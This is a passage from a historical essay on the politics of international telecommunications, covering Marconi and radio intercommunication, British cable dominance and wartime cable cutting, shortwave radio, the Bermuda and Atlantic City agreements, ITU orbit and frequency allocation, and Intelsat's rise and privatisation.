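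Solari replied for Italy that the different systems would work together unreliably, that operators would need uniform training, and that companies with expensive networks would have to serve ships with cheap sets. He proposed that all countries adopt a single system for the time being. He said he had no fixed preference, but that he had received more than 2,000 words over 4,000 kilometres with Marconi's apparatus and doubted any other could do as well. His colleagues would have accepted several systems if an international commission first approved each one. Bordelongue, the French delegate, asked who would judge the systems. He also pointed out that cable companies had to take everybody's messages, and saw no reason to treat a radio company better.

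Britain asked for compensation for the Marconi company. Its delegate, Lamb, suggested a surtax instead of an indemnity paid by governments. A station could then charge more for each message it exchanged with a ship using another system. Wachenfeld, for Germany, answered that Marconi would gain traffic and lose only "the hope of creating a monopoly".

Seven governments signed a protocol that obliged coast stations to serve ships regardless of which radio system the ships used. Britain and Italy attached reservations instead. The protocol did not cover messages between ships. The American delegates had advised against including them, partly because nobody could enforce such a rule on the high seas, but three years later the United States supported one.

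### Berlin, 1906

The full conference opened on 3 October 1906 with 27 governments. Article 3 of the German draft required coast stations and ships to exchange telegrams whatever radio system they used, a duty called intercommunication. According to the US ambassador's report, *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906), Britain had the vote on the article postponed until delegates had dealt with the rest of the convention. The Americans feared that amendments elsewhere would weaken the article, so they declared it indispensable in its unmodified form. The conference adopted it unchanged.

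Historians differ on how hard Britain resisted. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) says the British delegation made its strongest effort to defeat Article 3. Balbi writes that Britain immediately supported intercommunication and asked only for exceptions, and that Marconi's managing director complained of its "volte face". Balbi's version seems better, because Howeth relies on the American delegates, who were reporting a victory, and because clause 10 had already freed the British government to accept such a rule. At Berlin the chief British delegate, Babington Smith, said Britain wanted to keep its existing service if necessary and open other stations to everyone.

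The conference gave Britain that exception in a final protocol, which let each government exempt chosen coastal stations from Article 3 if it opened others that met the public's needs in the same area. The exemption suited countries with Marconi contracts, while Article 3 remained the general rule.

The main dispute was over messages between ships. The Americans proposed a duty to exchange them, and at first no other delegation supported the proposal. A British delegate told the Americans that his side would fight them "tooth and nail". Britain then offered to accept the duty for messages about saving life and property, and Germany suggested adding messages about navigation. The Americans refused both compromises and won the vote by a large majority. Britain could not sign such a clause, so the conference moved it into a separate supplementary agreement, and Britain stayed.

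| What the conference decided in 1906 | Who stayed out or kept an exception |
|---|---|
| Article 3: ships and coast stations must exchange messages | All 27 signed, but Italy said it could not ratify until its Marconi contracts ended or changed |
| Governments may exempt chosen coastal stations | Britain, Denmark, France, Italy, Japan, Persia, Portugal, Spain and Turkey kept this right; the other 18 gave it up |
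| Supplementary agreement: ships must exchange messages with each other | Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not sign |

Britain also tried again for a surtax on messages between different systems, and lost overwhelmingly. By Howeth's account, the delegates saw the plan as a way to make other countries help pay what Britain might owe Marconi. Heads of agreement in the Public Record Office would let Marconi's company collect a similar surtax for seven years, and would release the Admiralty and Lloyd's from their duty to refuse other systems.

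Britain had reason to settle because Article 14 let members set their own terms for messages from stations outside the convention. If Britain had walked out, its ships would have depended on the goodwill of foreign coast stations. The other governments had a tolerable outside option, in the terms of the earlier bargaining example, because they controlled the licences on their own shores and could buy apparatus from several makers. The closed network therefore gave Marconi much more power over shipowners than over governments.

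Britain and the other powers also argued over votes. Britain claimed votes for its colonies at the next conference, and the Americans said they would then want extra votes too. Article 12 gave each country one vote but let later conferences count colonies as countries, with a limit of six votes for any government and its possessions combined.

### Patents, costs and interference

Marconi told the Italian navy ministry in 1904 that rival systems were copies of his own, and that exchanging messages with them would endorse the copying. This objection was weak, because accepting a message from a rival's set did not license the set, and the company could still sue the maker. The British war secretary, Richard Haldane, told the Commons that under the 1904 agreement the company accepted intercommunication without prejudice to its patent rights. Waterbury noted that inventors in different countries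 had made some of the same discoveries at almost the same time, which made the outcome of such suits doubtful. By refusing messages, the company could punish alleged infringers without first winning in court.

The argument about cost was stronger. Stephen Gwynn, an Irish member, told the Commons that the company had a capital of £750,000 and had spent a very large part of it on building its organisation. Under the convention, anybody who bought a set could use that organisation. The convention did let stations charge for each message, at maximum rates that Babington Smith considered somewhat high for ordinary stations. But these fees did not replace the advantage that closed stations gave the company in supplying sets, so the company was right that it would lose something of value. That loss did not necessarily entitle it to compensation, at least in Britain, where it had accepted the risk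 in clause 10.

The Americans told the conference that the US Navy was using eight radio systems at its coastal and ship stations, and that three years of experiments had convinced it that they could work together. Stations of different makes worked close to each other without trouble, while some neighbouring stations with identical equipment interfered with each other. The Isle of Wight operator had also exchanged signals with Prince Henry's ship before refusing its message, so the company's own station could work with a rival's set.

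The Navy's evidence is limited because one organisation ran all eight systems. Rival operators on a crowded coast were a harder test. In the autumn of 1906 Admiral Robley Evans reported to President Roosevelt that commercial stations could completely block naval messages, and that Marconi's stations in particular would not give way. But he blamed similar wavelengths and the lack of common control, and did not blame differences between makes of equipment.

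Gwynn raised a better technical objection. The convention's regulations limited public messages to wavelengths of 300 and 600 metres, so if three ships called one station at once, at least two would be on the same wavelength. His arithmetic was right, but this is an objection to the choice of wavelengths, not to intercommunication. He also feared that requiring intercommunication would hold radio back to the level of its crudest instruments. The final protocol partly addressed this by allowing systems that could not communicate with others, unless their makers had designed them that way merely to keep others out.

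### Ratification and the London conference of 1912

In July 1907 Sassoon and Gwynn tried to stop Britain from ratifying the convention. Haldane replied that both armed services, the government's defence committee, the Post Office and even Lloyd's favoured it, and the Commons rejected Sassoon and Gwynn's motion. Sydney Buxton, the Postmaster-General, had told colonial leaders earlier that year that the Admiralty would think it "a very serious matter" if Britain stayed out, according to papers in the National Library of New Zealand. In 1879 the cable companies had persuaded the Post Office that their profits were a national interest. Marconi could not do the same, probably because the Admiralty expected open exchange to be useful in war. In September 1909 Buxton announced that the Post Office would take over all of Marconi's coast stations for ship traffic and use the company's patents for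 that service without royalties for fourteen years (Hansard, 1909).

The Marconi company did better in Washington. In January 1908 John Griggs, a former US Attorney General and by then president of the American Marconi company, told a Senate committee that the treaty took his company's property and impaired its patents. An American rival, the National Electric Signaling Company, also opposed the treaty because it feared for its own patents. The Senate shelved the treaty, so the United States, which had fought hardest for intercommunication, stayed out when it took effect in July 1908.

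Italy remained bound to Marconi by contract until February 1911. France and Germany had pressed Italy to accept their ships' apparatus, and it could not ratify the Berlin convention or take part in the next conference under the old contract. In the revised contract, Marconi let Italian land stations exchange messages with French and German ships, and let Italian ships in foreign waters communicate with ships using any system. Balbi dates the effective end of the company's refusal to communicate with other systems to this revision.

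The next conference met in London in June 1912, weeks after the *Titanic* sank. Its convention (His Majesty's Stationery Office, *International Radiotelegraph Convention*, 1913) moved the duty of ships to exchange messages with each other, whatever their equipment, into Article 3 and dropped the exemption for chosen coastal stations. Britain, Italy and Japan, which had declined the ship-to-ship agreement in 1906, signed the new convention. The regulations left every station free to choose its apparatus but required ships to be able to use the 300- and 600-metre wavelengths. They therefore standardised wavelengths and procedures, whereas Marconi had wanted stations to use the same make of equipment.

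The London conference also settled the colonial votes. Britain gained one each for South Africa, Australia, Canada, India and New Zealand, which brought it to the limit of six. France, Germany, Russia and the United States also reached six, with the American total including votes for Alaska, Hawaii, the Philippines, Puerto Rico and the Panama Canal Zone. Sassoon had complained in 1907 that Britain would have no more voice than Persia or Uruguay. Britain now had more votes than either country, but it owed the extra votes to its empire, not its radio stations, and four rivals had just as many.

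The company's business survived the rule it had fought. Balbi reproduces a 1919 advertisement in which Marconi still promised "unrivalled wireless service" on the seven seas. According to the Maritime Archaeology Trust, radio spread fairly quickly on passenger ships, mail ships and tankers after 1907. A 1910 American law required it on most passenger ships using US ports. But the company lost control of the rules while ships were still adopting radio.

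## War, shortwave radio and the end of British cable dominance, 1914 to 1947

The radio conventions of 1906 and 1912 dealt mainly with ships. Marconi opened transatlantic stations in 1907, but in 1914 cables still carried most telegrams between continents, and British firms still owned more than half of the world's cable mileage. Britain's wartime use of the cables then gave other governments a reason to build their own networks, and radio became so cheap that cables were no longer profitable. By the end of the Second World War, Britain was bargaining with the United States to save what it could of its cable system.

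### Cable warfare, 1914 to 1918

In 1912 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned British strategy, approved a scheme to isolate Germany by cutting all its main international cables. The Post Office would do the work under Admiralty direction. The naval historian Boyd, in *The security of subsea cables*, describes how the cable ship *Alert* cut the lines that ran from Emden down the Channel to France, Spain, Africa and the Americas in August 1914. Other crews cut Germany's cables to Britain, the line between Liberia and Brazil, and the lines to the Azores and New York.

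Germany could still use neutral cables, but these passed through British-controlled territory, and Britain demanded copies of all their traffic. This access let British codebreakers read a telegram that the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent in January 1917 over an American diplomatic line through London. The telegram proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States, and its publication helped to bring the United States into the war.

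German crews cut cables too. They first tried to isolate Russia by cutting lines in the Baltic and the Black Sea, and Britain replied by laying new ones around northern Norway. From 1915 they attacked the cables between Britain and its neutral neighbours across the North Sea, but Britain controlled enough of that sea to repair them. Germany left the Allied transatlantic cables alone at first, because it judged that cutting them would harm its own communications as much as the Allies'. This calculation was much the same as the one in Fishman's account of chokepoints. After the United States entered the war, Germany changed its mind, and in the last year of the war U-boats cut many cables, though never enough at once to isolate Britain.

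Britain gained a great deal militarily from its cables, but the way it used them gave several other countries a strong reason to stop depending on them.

### The Radio Corporation of America

Until the mid-1920s, long-distance radio used wavelengths measured in kilometres, which only very powerful transmitters could send across an ocean. The best was the Alexanderson alternator, made by the American company General Electric. Just after the war, Marconi offered about $3 million for 24 complete transmitters, and then another $1 million towards development costs. According to *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963), two US naval officers, Stanford Hooper and Admiral William Bullard, stopped the sale. They met General Electric's executives in New York in April 1919. Bullard argued that the sale would give Britain a monopoly of world communications, and the directors voted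 to break off the talks.

General Electric had spent over $1 million on a machine that now had no ready buyer. The officers suggested that the company start an international radio service itself, and it set about buying Marconi's American subsidiary. The British directors sold reluctantly that September, partly because they believed Congress might ban foreign control of radio stations in the United States. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on 17 October 1919. Only US citizens could be directors or officers, foreigners could vote no more than 20 percent of the stock, and Bullard sat in on board meetings for the government. RCA took over Marconi's American patents, its high-power stations there and a contract to maintain the radio equipment on 400 ships. In *A Quarter-Century of Radio Progress* (1944), RCA described its original purpose as giving the United States "pre-eminence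 in international radio communications".

No law prevented General Electric from selling the alternator, but the Navy persuaded it not to. Governments now use export controls to get the same result. The Navy also got the leading foreign firm out of the American market.

It is harder to say how much of this was a reaction to Britain's use of its cables. President Wilson, in Paris for the peace conference, had read a brief by his communications adviser, Walter Rogers, on how Britain had come to dominate the cables, and his Postmaster General had cabled him a similar warning. Bullard told General Electric that Wilson personally wanted an American radio company. But the President's part came under scrutiny only in 1929, after he and Bullard had died, and Howeth's account of it is partly inference. The Navy also had older complaints about American Marconi. Around the start of the war, Hooper had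 told its head that the company should free itself from British control and stop trying to sell the Navy equipment that did not meet Navy specifications. The war probably strengthened a policy that some officers already favoured.

Washington took control of cable landings as well. In 1920 Wilson sent warships to stop Western Union from landing a cable at Miami that would have connected with the lines of a British company with exclusive rights in Brazil. An act of May 1921 required a presidential licence to land a cable from a foreign country in the United States, and allowed the President to withhold one if that would help American companies win landing rights abroad. The act gave the United States some leverage against the exclusive contracts that the Eastern group had collected since the 1870s. This leverage depended on control of the shore rather than ownership of cables.

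### The balance in 1923

France, which had few cables, invested heavily in radio to bypass the British ones. Its station at Sainte-Assise, near Paris, had sixteen towers, each almost as tall as the Eiffel Tower, and used 1,000 kilowatts of electricity, as much as a small town. Headrick gives the power of each country's long-distance stations in 1923:

| | Power of high-power stations, 1923 |
|---|---|
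| United States | 3,400 kilowatts |
| France | 3,150 kilowatts |
| British Empire | 700 kilowatts |
| Germany | 600 kilowatts |

The British Empire had about 9 percent of this total, hardly more than defeated Germany. The British government was short of money and already had cables to its colonies, so it hesitated to subsidise radio. By the same year RCA carried 30 percent of North Atlantic traffic and 50 percent of Pacific traffic.

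Headrick concludes that Britain's predominance had vanished by then, but this seems too early. The kilowatt figures cover only radio transmitters, not cables. RCA won its share mainly because every cable was full and radio stations were much quicker to build, so much of its business was probably traffic that the cables could not have carried. American companies controlled most of the North Atlantic cables anyway. A pair of transatlantic radio stations cost up to $4 million, against $7 million for a cable, but cables were more reliable and worked around the clock. The Eastern group still had the business on the routes to India, Australia and southern Africa.

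### Shortwave

Marconi himself ended this balance with shortwave radio. In the autumn of 1924 he sent experimental sets abroad, and operators in Montreal, Buenos Aires and Sydney received signals from England for twenty-three and a half hours a day. A shortwave transmitter cost one-twentieth as much as a long-wave station of the same reach and used one-fiftieth of the electricity. It also carried up to 200 words a minute, as fast as the newest cables. In 1926 Marconi admitted to American engineers that he had led everyone into building stations hundreds of times more powerful than necessary.

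The British Post Office opened shortwave services to the Empire on Marconi's "beam" system, which concentrated the signal in one direction. Headrick reports a rate to Australia of four pence a word, one-twelfth the price of a cablegram. Within six months the Post Office had taken 65 percent of the cable traffic to India and Australia, and 50 percent of the transpacific traffic. A French service to Indochina took 70 percent of the traffic on its route within a year.

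The cable companies cut their own rates in response, so the price gap cannot have stayed that wide. They then lost money both on the messages that went by radio and on the cheaper ones they kept. There was no crisis on the route to Canada, where cable and radio charged the same. Many customers evidently had no strong preference between cable and radio and chose whichever was cheaper.

### The merger of 1928 and 1929

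The governments of Britain, the Dominions and India met in London in 1928 to decide what to do. An American reviewer for the U.S. Naval Institute thought that the beam service to Australia, in particular, had forced the meeting. The conference found that the beam services made such high profits that they could always undercut the cables (New Zealand House of Representatives, *Imperial Wireless and Cables Conference, 1928*, 1928). The Eastern companies might therefore prefer to close down at once, distribute their large reserves to shareholders and sell the cables to the highest bidder. The conference had evidence that the bidder might be foreign.

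It considered five courses: doing nothing, subsidising the cables, guaranteeing them a minimum revenue, pooling the earnings of cable and radio on some routes, and merging the two. It rejected doing nothing because the governments would have had to buy the essential cables themselves or let others take them over. It also rejected subsidies, and thought a revenue guarantee would soon cost public money. A merger would let radio profits pay for the cables.

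The new operating company, Imperial and International Communications, started work in 1929 and took the name Cable and Wireless in 1934. It combined the cables of the Eastern group with Marconi's radio services. Governments sold it their cables in the Pacific, the Atlantic and the West Indies, and leased it the Post Office's beam stations for twenty-five years at £250,000 a year plus a share of extra profits. In return, it could not raise its rates without the approval of a committee of Commonwealth governments. It also had to stay under British control and let the governments take over its network in wartime.

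Cable owners elsewhere had less reason to keep unprofitable lines. Western Union kept only its most profitable cables, and France simply abandoned its own.

### How much each cause explains

Britain lost its dominance in cables partly because it had provoked its rivals and partly because shortwave radio was cheaper. Shortwave would almost certainly have ruined the cable business even if Britain had never cut anyone's cables or censored their telegrams. Cables lost most of their traffic even on the routes to India and Australia, which ran between parts of the Empire and involved no foreign government. The competitor there was the British Post Office, using a British company's invention.

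Britain's rivals had done less damage by 1923. They had taken much of the growth in traffic, at great expense, but the British cables were still full. Shortwave then devalued both the British cables and the expensive long-wave stations in France and the United States.

The reaction to British power helps explain why Britain could not carry its lead over to shortwave. If Marconi had still owned its American subsidiary, one company would have had stations on both sides of the Atlantic when the new equipment came into use. Instead, RCA held the American side. But shortwave sets were cheap enough for small towns and remote outposts, so Britain could hardly have kept other countries from acquiring them, whatever it had done in 1914. Shortwave therefore accounts for most of the commercial loss and much of the political one. The reaction mattered mainly in the United States and France, where it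 brought forward a loss that shortwave would probably have caused some years later.

Britain's own policy after 1928 also counts against it. Collins (2012) argues in *The Bermuda Agreement on Telecommunications 1945* that people with an interest in cables dominated both the merged company and the bodies that supervised it, so radio developed more slowly than its supporters had hoped. Australia complained most. It wanted cheaper telegrams to Britain, and its government held a large stake in the radio company Amalgamated Wireless.

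In terms of the bargaining example, shortwave raised *y*, the others' outside option, for almost everyone at once. Britain had been able to cut Germany's cables as soon as war began in 1914, but shortwave links had no cables to cut.

### Cables in the Second World War

Britain kept its cables mainly because anyone with a suitable receiver could listen to a radio link. It spent an estimated $2.5 million a year maintaining barely used lines, such as the one between Sierra Leone and Ascension Island.

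The policy helped Britain after 1939. According to Headrick, Britain's cable messages to the United States and the Empire stayed secret throughout the war, while the Allies regularly read German and Japanese radio traffic. The Allies also had to break the codes, but codebreakers had nothing to work on when a message went by cable. Boyd describes British attempts to force the enemy to use radio instead of cables for this reason. In September 1939 Britain cut the German lines from Emden to Lisbon and to New York, and at the end of the war the crew of a midget submarine, XE-4, cut the Japanese cable that linked Saigon to Singapore and Hong Kong.

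Secrecy was the longest-lasting advantage Britain gained from its cables. The last of the old copper lines stayed in use until the 1950s, about 25 years after they had stopped covering their costs.

### A closed Commonwealth or an open market

By 1944 the United States wanted the Commonwealth to open its network. American forces had built radio stations around the world, including many in Australia, and American companies wanted to use them after the war. James Fly, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, called for "complete freedom for all peoples of the world" to communicate directly. He complained that England could dictate the terms on which Americans communicated with important parts of its empire. Britain had recently refused an American company, Mackay Radio, direct circuits to Burma and the Malay States.

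Collins thinks Fly's idealistic language was at least partly sincere, not just cover for American business, and points out that Fly went on to chair the American Civil Liberties Union. The companies and the idealists wanted the same thing here, so we cannot tell from this episode which motive counted for more.

Edward Wilshaw, the chairman of Cable and Wireless, predicted the ruin of his company. His best argument was that connecting a small new network to a large established one helps the new one more, because its users can reach many new people while users of the large one can reach only a few. The company feared that the French, Belgians, Dutch and Portuguese would ask for connections next. Collins accepts the network argument but adds that the established network also gains something, and that the company was defending a monopoly that no longer suited the governments it served. The partner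 governments wanted more say over their own communications, and in 1946 Britain nationalised the company with little opposition.

The two sides met in Bermuda in November 1945. The Americans wanted no limits on new radio circuits, and wanted those circuits to carry messages in transit to third countries. Britain would accept new circuits only where the existing network was full, and no transit traffic at all. The result lay in between:

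- The United States kept its wartime circuits to Australia, India and New Zealand but gave up three others. It could open new ones to places such as South Africa, Hong Kong and Singapore.
- Direct circuits would normally carry only messages that began and ended in the two countries they joined.
- Rates would fall, but the Commonwealth could count the cost of its cables when setting them, and it kept its preferential rates for telegrams within the Empire.

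*The Economist* put the gains at £1.5 million for the United States and £260,000 for the Empire, which fits Wilshaw's argument about who benefits from a connection. Britain had little economic strength left, but a radio circuit needs a station and a government's consent at each end, and controlling one end got Britain a better bargain than its cables alone could have. American companies then found they could not make enough money at the agreed rates. In 1949 the parties met again at American request and raised the ceiling from 30 to 40 cents a word.

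### Atlantic City, 1947

American plans for a world agency had already failed once. In October 1920 delegates from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan met in Washington and drafted a Universal Electrical Communications Union, which would have regulated telegraphs, telephones, cables and radio together. Rogers was one of its chief promoters. The historian John shows in *When Techno-Diplomacy Failed* that American companies defeated it. Western Union and the Commercial Cable Company expected an agency of governments to favour state-owned networks. RCA published a pamphlet that presented the plan as a British trick, although American officials had been among the plan's keenest supporters. The United States led the world in high-power radio at the time, but its government and companies could not agree on which international rules to seek.

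The United States did better at a radio conference in Washington in 1927, where governments agreed to allocate frequencies by type of service instead of by country. John argues that this favoured technically advanced operators, including American companies. In 1932 the ITU relaxed its rules to give companies a larger role in technical work, and the United States finally joined.

In September 1946 the American government asked the ITU to invite its members to Atlantic City, New Jersey, according to the ITU's *International Telecommunications Conference (Atlantic City, 1947)*. The United States hosted the talks from May to October 1947, when it had the strongest economy in the world and a far larger radio network than before the war. According to research by the historian Frank Beyersdorf, summarised by Tworek and Müller, the State Department and the FCC hoped to open the international telecommunications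 market through an agency with authority over national governments. European and Commonwealth governments saw the plan as a barely disguised drive for American cultural dominance, and they kept regulation with the ITU.

The old union's member governments had unusually little to lose if the negotiations failed, because the union would continue and most of them ran their own telephone and telegraph monopolies at home. The United States needed their consent to create an agency with power over them, but it had little to offer that they valued more than control of those monopolies. It could still bargain with one government at a time, as it had in Bermuda.

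John sees Atlantic City as the point at which the United States became a dominant player in international communications. This fits Beyersdorf's account, because American companies did well under the rules that followed. The conferences also gave the ITU a standing council, a link to the United Nations and a board to register radio frequencies, which later spectrum rules would build on. But each member kept the right to block any telegram, broadcast or telephone call that broke its laws or threatened its national interest, a right that European governments had written into their telegraph treaties in the 1850s.

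## Radio spectrum and satellites, 1947 to 2001

The board that governments created at Atlantic City in 1947 to register radio frequencies became much more important once satellites carried telephone calls and television. *The commons in the sky* (1982) explains that, to avoid interference, a station needs a frequency to itself over the whole area its signal covers. Most communications satellites also need a place in the geostationary orbit, about 22,300 miles above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same spot on the earth. Ronalds's *Plugging-in the Third World* gives an industry estimate from the late 1970s that satellites serving the Northern Hemisphere should be four or five degrees apart. At that spacing, the orbit has room for only 72 to 90 satellites in any one frequency band, unless their beams cover different parts of the world.

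### How the ITU allocates and registers frequencies

At a radio conference, governments allocate frequency bands to services, such as broadcasting or satellite telephony, rather than to countries. A government can then assign a frequency to one of its own stations and, for a satellite, choose an orbital position. Sometimes a conference also agrees on a plan that allots frequencies to particular countries, whether or not they are ready to use them. No such plan covered satellites until 1977.

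Without a plan, a satellite's rights depend on when it was entered in the ITU's register. *International Regulation of Satellite Telecommunications After the Space WARC* (Smith, 1989), by an American lawyer who served on US delegations to the ITU, describes the procedure before 1988. Two to five years before a satellite came into service, its government sent the technical details to the International Frequency Registration Board, which published them. Other governments had four months to comment. After that, the satellite's government negotiated with every government whose satellites might suffer interference. The board then checked the proposal and entered it in the Master Register, and later satellites had to avoid interfering with the registered one.

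People called this "first come, first served". The holder of an earlier registration had no legal duty to change anything, so the newcomer had to adapt. Registration had no real time limit, and an owner could keep a place indefinitely by replacing a worn-out satellite with another of the same type. India negotiated places for its satellites with the Soviet Union and with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, but complained that it had suffered a severe penalty.

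Early users also filled the C-band, the cheapest part of the spectrum for satellites. Rain weakens signals at higher frequencies, so a satellite there needs more power. Levin's *Latecomer Cost Handicap* reports that American satellites in the higher Ku-band cost about $930,000 a year for each transponder (the unit that receives and resends a signal), against $386,000 in the C-band. But this compares only four satellites with 25, and another estimate Levin cites implies a penalty of at most 30 percent. Latecomers also benefited from the pioneers' research. Intelsat's investment cost per circuit per year fell from $32,500 in 1965 to $662 in 1986, so a latecomer that paid double would still have paid far less than the pioneers.

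Smith adds that the system never failed to find room for a satellite. When the board asked governments about difficulties, 35 replied, and only France, India and Mexico reported any. This is weak evidence that the rule was fair, because most developing countries had never tried to register a satellite. They feared that the good places would be gone by the time they could register one.

The United States gained a great deal from this rule but had asked for a different one. In 1947 it wanted a board with power "to police the air" and an "engineered spectrum", in which plans would match each country's needs to particular frequencies. It opposed giving earlier users a right of priority because that would interfere with planning. Other governments would not give a board such power, and the conference agreed only that registered stations would enjoy "international recognition". In practice this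 protected whoever had registered first, much as the rules of the 1927 Washington conference had. Governments gave up on planning the whole spectrum in 1959 because they had asked for far more frequencies than existed and the Soviet Union and its allies opposed the idea. The United States had failed to get its preferred rule when its lead was greatest, and it then defended the one that was adopted.

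### The campaign for reserved places, 1963 to 1988

Colonial empires once held up to six votes each at radio conferences. As colonies became independent, each new state gained its own vote, and by 1979 developing countries had a majority. Ronalds pointed out that Chad's vote would count as much as the United States' vote.

Developing countries had first tried and failed to change the first-come rule in 1963, at a conference that set aside more than 6,000 megahertz for satellites and other space services. Algeria, Kuwait and the United Arab Republic called for worldwide plans, and Israel wanted to abandon or change the rule. Richer countries argued that nobody would pay for costly satellites without the protection it gave, and the conference kept the rule. According to the space lawyer Ram Jakhu, whom Smith cites, the developing countries' delegations were too small to keep up with all the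 committees.

The number of countries on each side of a dispute counted for more in the 1970s. In 1973 the ITU's members wrote into its convention that frequencies and the geostationary orbit were limited natural resources to which countries should have "equitable access". In 1974 a maritime conference gave short-wave frequencies to countries without ships or a coastline. In 1977 another conference reserved orbital positions and frequencies for every country in Europe, Africa, Asia and Australasia to broadcast satellite television directly to homes. Most countries got four or five channels, but Australia got 36 and the Soviet Union 65. The countries of the Americas agreed on their own plan in 1983.

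No such television satellites were in service in 1977, so the plan restricted only future owners. Ronalds, a former director of the American station Radio Liberty, thought it indirectly gave governments a veto over foreign satellite television, because each country had exclusive use of its own frequencies.

Developing countries wanted the same for the fixed-satellite service, which carries telephone calls, data and television between ground stations and already had many satellites. Before the 1979 radio conference, the American senator Harrison Schmitt suggested that the United States might respond to a fixed plan by founding a rival organisation based on "capability, use and need". Ronalds doubted that America's allies would follow and warned that much of the radio spectrum might turn into noise. He contrasted this with deep-sea mining, where a country with capital and technology could go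 ahead alone. In terms of the bargaining example, the United States had a poor outside option despite its lead in satellites.

As a compromise, the 1979 conference called a further conference, in two sessions, to "guarantee in practice" equitable access for all countries, either through a plan or by other means. The American delegation put on record that it understood "planning" very broadly. More than 100 countries attended the sessions in 1985 and 1988.

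| What developing countries wanted | Position after 1988 |
|---|---|
| Reserved places for television satellites | Granted, by the plans of 1977 and 1983 |
| A reserved orbital position and frequencies for each country's fixed satellites | Granted, but only in certain bands |
| An end to "first come, first served" | Refused for the conventional bands, including the main part of the C-band |
| A duty on existing owners to make room | Both sides must try to solve problems, with no formula for sharing the cost |
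| Richer countries to leave the C-band | Withdrawn in 1982 after strong resistance |

The 1988 plan also gave existing owners some flexibility. Each country's reserved position could move within a set arc of the orbit to fit around other satellites. The 1985 session had expected new systems in the conventional bands to go through group negotiations routinely, but by 1988 governments had limited these negotiations to exceptional cases and made attendance optional.

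The developing countries were less united by then. Smith observed that Algeria, Kenya and Colombia, which had no satellites, often took the lead, whereas developing countries that had acquired satellites since the 1970s tended to be moderates. These countries now had registrations of their own to protect. A rule that favours early users can therefore gain supporters as newcomers acquire registrations, even if the first users are losing their lead.

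### Intelsat under American control

For most of the 1960s, only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch communications satellites. The US Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created Comsat, a private company under some federal supervision, to build a global system with foreign partners. The act required Comsat to buy its launches from the US government (Hadar, 1991, *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements*). The United States also wanted a working system before the Soviet Union had one.

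Comsat first proposed to own the whole system and lease channels to foreign telephone administrations. European governments rejected this monopoly. They wanted a share of the investment and the engineering work, and an organisation in which every member had one vote. Comsat then offered a consortium whose members would pay for the satellites jointly, with Comsat holding the largest share and managing the system.

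The Europeans had no rockets to match the American ones, and the American negotiators were in a hurry, so in August 1964 the Europeans accepted the agreement that created Intelsat. Votes on its governing committee were proportional to each member's investment quota, and Comsat's was 61 percent. New members could reduce Comsat's share only to a little over 50 percent. As manager, Comsat also recommended designs and had the final say over purchases, and almost all satellite contracts went to American firms.

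The Europeans did win two points. They insisted that the arrangements be temporary, with proposals for permanent ones due by January 1969. They also refused to promise never to join another commercial satellite system, and the United States dropped its request for that promise. European governments evidently expected to be in a stronger position later and wanted to be free to use it.

The permanent agreements of 1971, which took effect in 1973, reduced American control. Each country's investment and its votes on the new Board of Governors now depended on its use of the satellites, so the American share fell as other countries sent more traffic. No member could cast more than 40 percent of the board's votes, however much it invested. Two other bodies, one for governments and one for their telephone organisations, gave each country one vote. Comsat had lost its role as manager by 1979.

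| Date | US share of votes on Intelsat's governing committee or board |
|---|---|
| 1964 | 61 percent |
| 1973 | At most 40 percent |
| 1985 | About 23 percent |
| 1999 | About 22 percent |
| 2001 | None, because the intergovernmental board ended with privatisation |

The 1985 figure comes from *The Great Satellite Shootout* (Cowhey and Aronson 1985), which also estimates that about half of Intelsat's traffic began or ended in the United States. The two figures are probably consistent because every call has two ends, so a country at one end of half the calls accounts for about a quarter of all use. American routes were still by far the most attractive to a competitor. Allocating votes by use therefore gave the United States much less weight inside Intelsat than it had in the market.

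The launch monopoly was eroding too. In the early 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and West German satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. This helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

### Rivals, fibre and privatisation

The 1971 agreements discouraged members from setting up international systems that would do Intelsat "significant economic harm". Katkin (2005), in *Communication Breakdown?*, doubts that Intelsat could have stopped a determined member. It did not stop the Europeans, who got approval for a regional system in 1979. According to Cowhey and Aronson, the European telephone ministries had said they would not use satellites at all without one, so Intelsat had no traffic to lose.

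The bigger challenge came from inside the United States. In March 1983 Orion, a small firm with no satellites and no known customers, asked the FCC, the American regulator, for permission to sell private transatlantic satellite links to large organisations. Intelsat spent $2 million in 1984 lobbying against Orion and other applicants. Intelsat charged the same price for a given service on busy and quiet routes, which helped poorer countries, and it argued that new firms would take the profitable traffic that paid for this. Its consultants expected the cost of using its satellites to rise by 15 to 36 percent if it lost its monopoly. Critics replied that many countries with little traffic were not poor, and that Intelsat's expensive ground stations did more than its prices to keep small users out.

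In November 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest required satellite systems separate from Intelsat. Two months later Intelsat adopted a resolution against such systems between the United States and Europe, which every member except the United States supported. The FCC authorised them anyway, and in 1988 PanAmSat launched the first private American satellite for international services. The United States had about 23 percent of the votes in Intelsat, but it controlled the licences and the busiest market, so it could overturn a rule it had itself wanted in 1964.

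The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in the same year, and a Pacific one followed in 1991. In 1982 Intelsat's Atlantic satellites had about 42,000 circuits, nearly as many as the 44,500 in Atlantic cables. By 1996 cables carried three times as much ordinary telephone traffic as satellites on American overseas routes, and six times as much private-line traffic. The OECD's *The Reform of International Satellite Organisations* (1996) still credits Intelsat with more than half of all international calls, but that figure comes from Intelsat and covers the whole world, including many places that had no cable. Even Intelsat's accounts show the shift, with ordinary telephone service falling from 60 percent of its revenue in 1992 to 52 percent in 1994.

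By 1999 more than 200 commercial satellites were in geostationary orbit, and only 17 of them were Intelsat's. Private competitors complained that Intelsat paid no taxes and was largely immune from lawsuits. Its managers and many of its members complained that decisions among more than 140 countries took too long and that its intergovernmental status made it hard to raise capital. In 2000 the US Congress passed a law requiring privatisation, which began in July 2001. Private investors bought the satellite business for $5 billion in 2005.

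A small treaty organisation remained to ensure that the new company kept serving countries with no other link. Because the company had come under American law, some developing countries feared that Washington could now order it to cut them off. Katkin considers this unlikely, since existing law protected universal service, and trade commitments would hinder any change to it. The United States gave up its votes in Intelsat and gained more legal authority over the company's satellites, though by then most international calls to and from America no longer depended on them.

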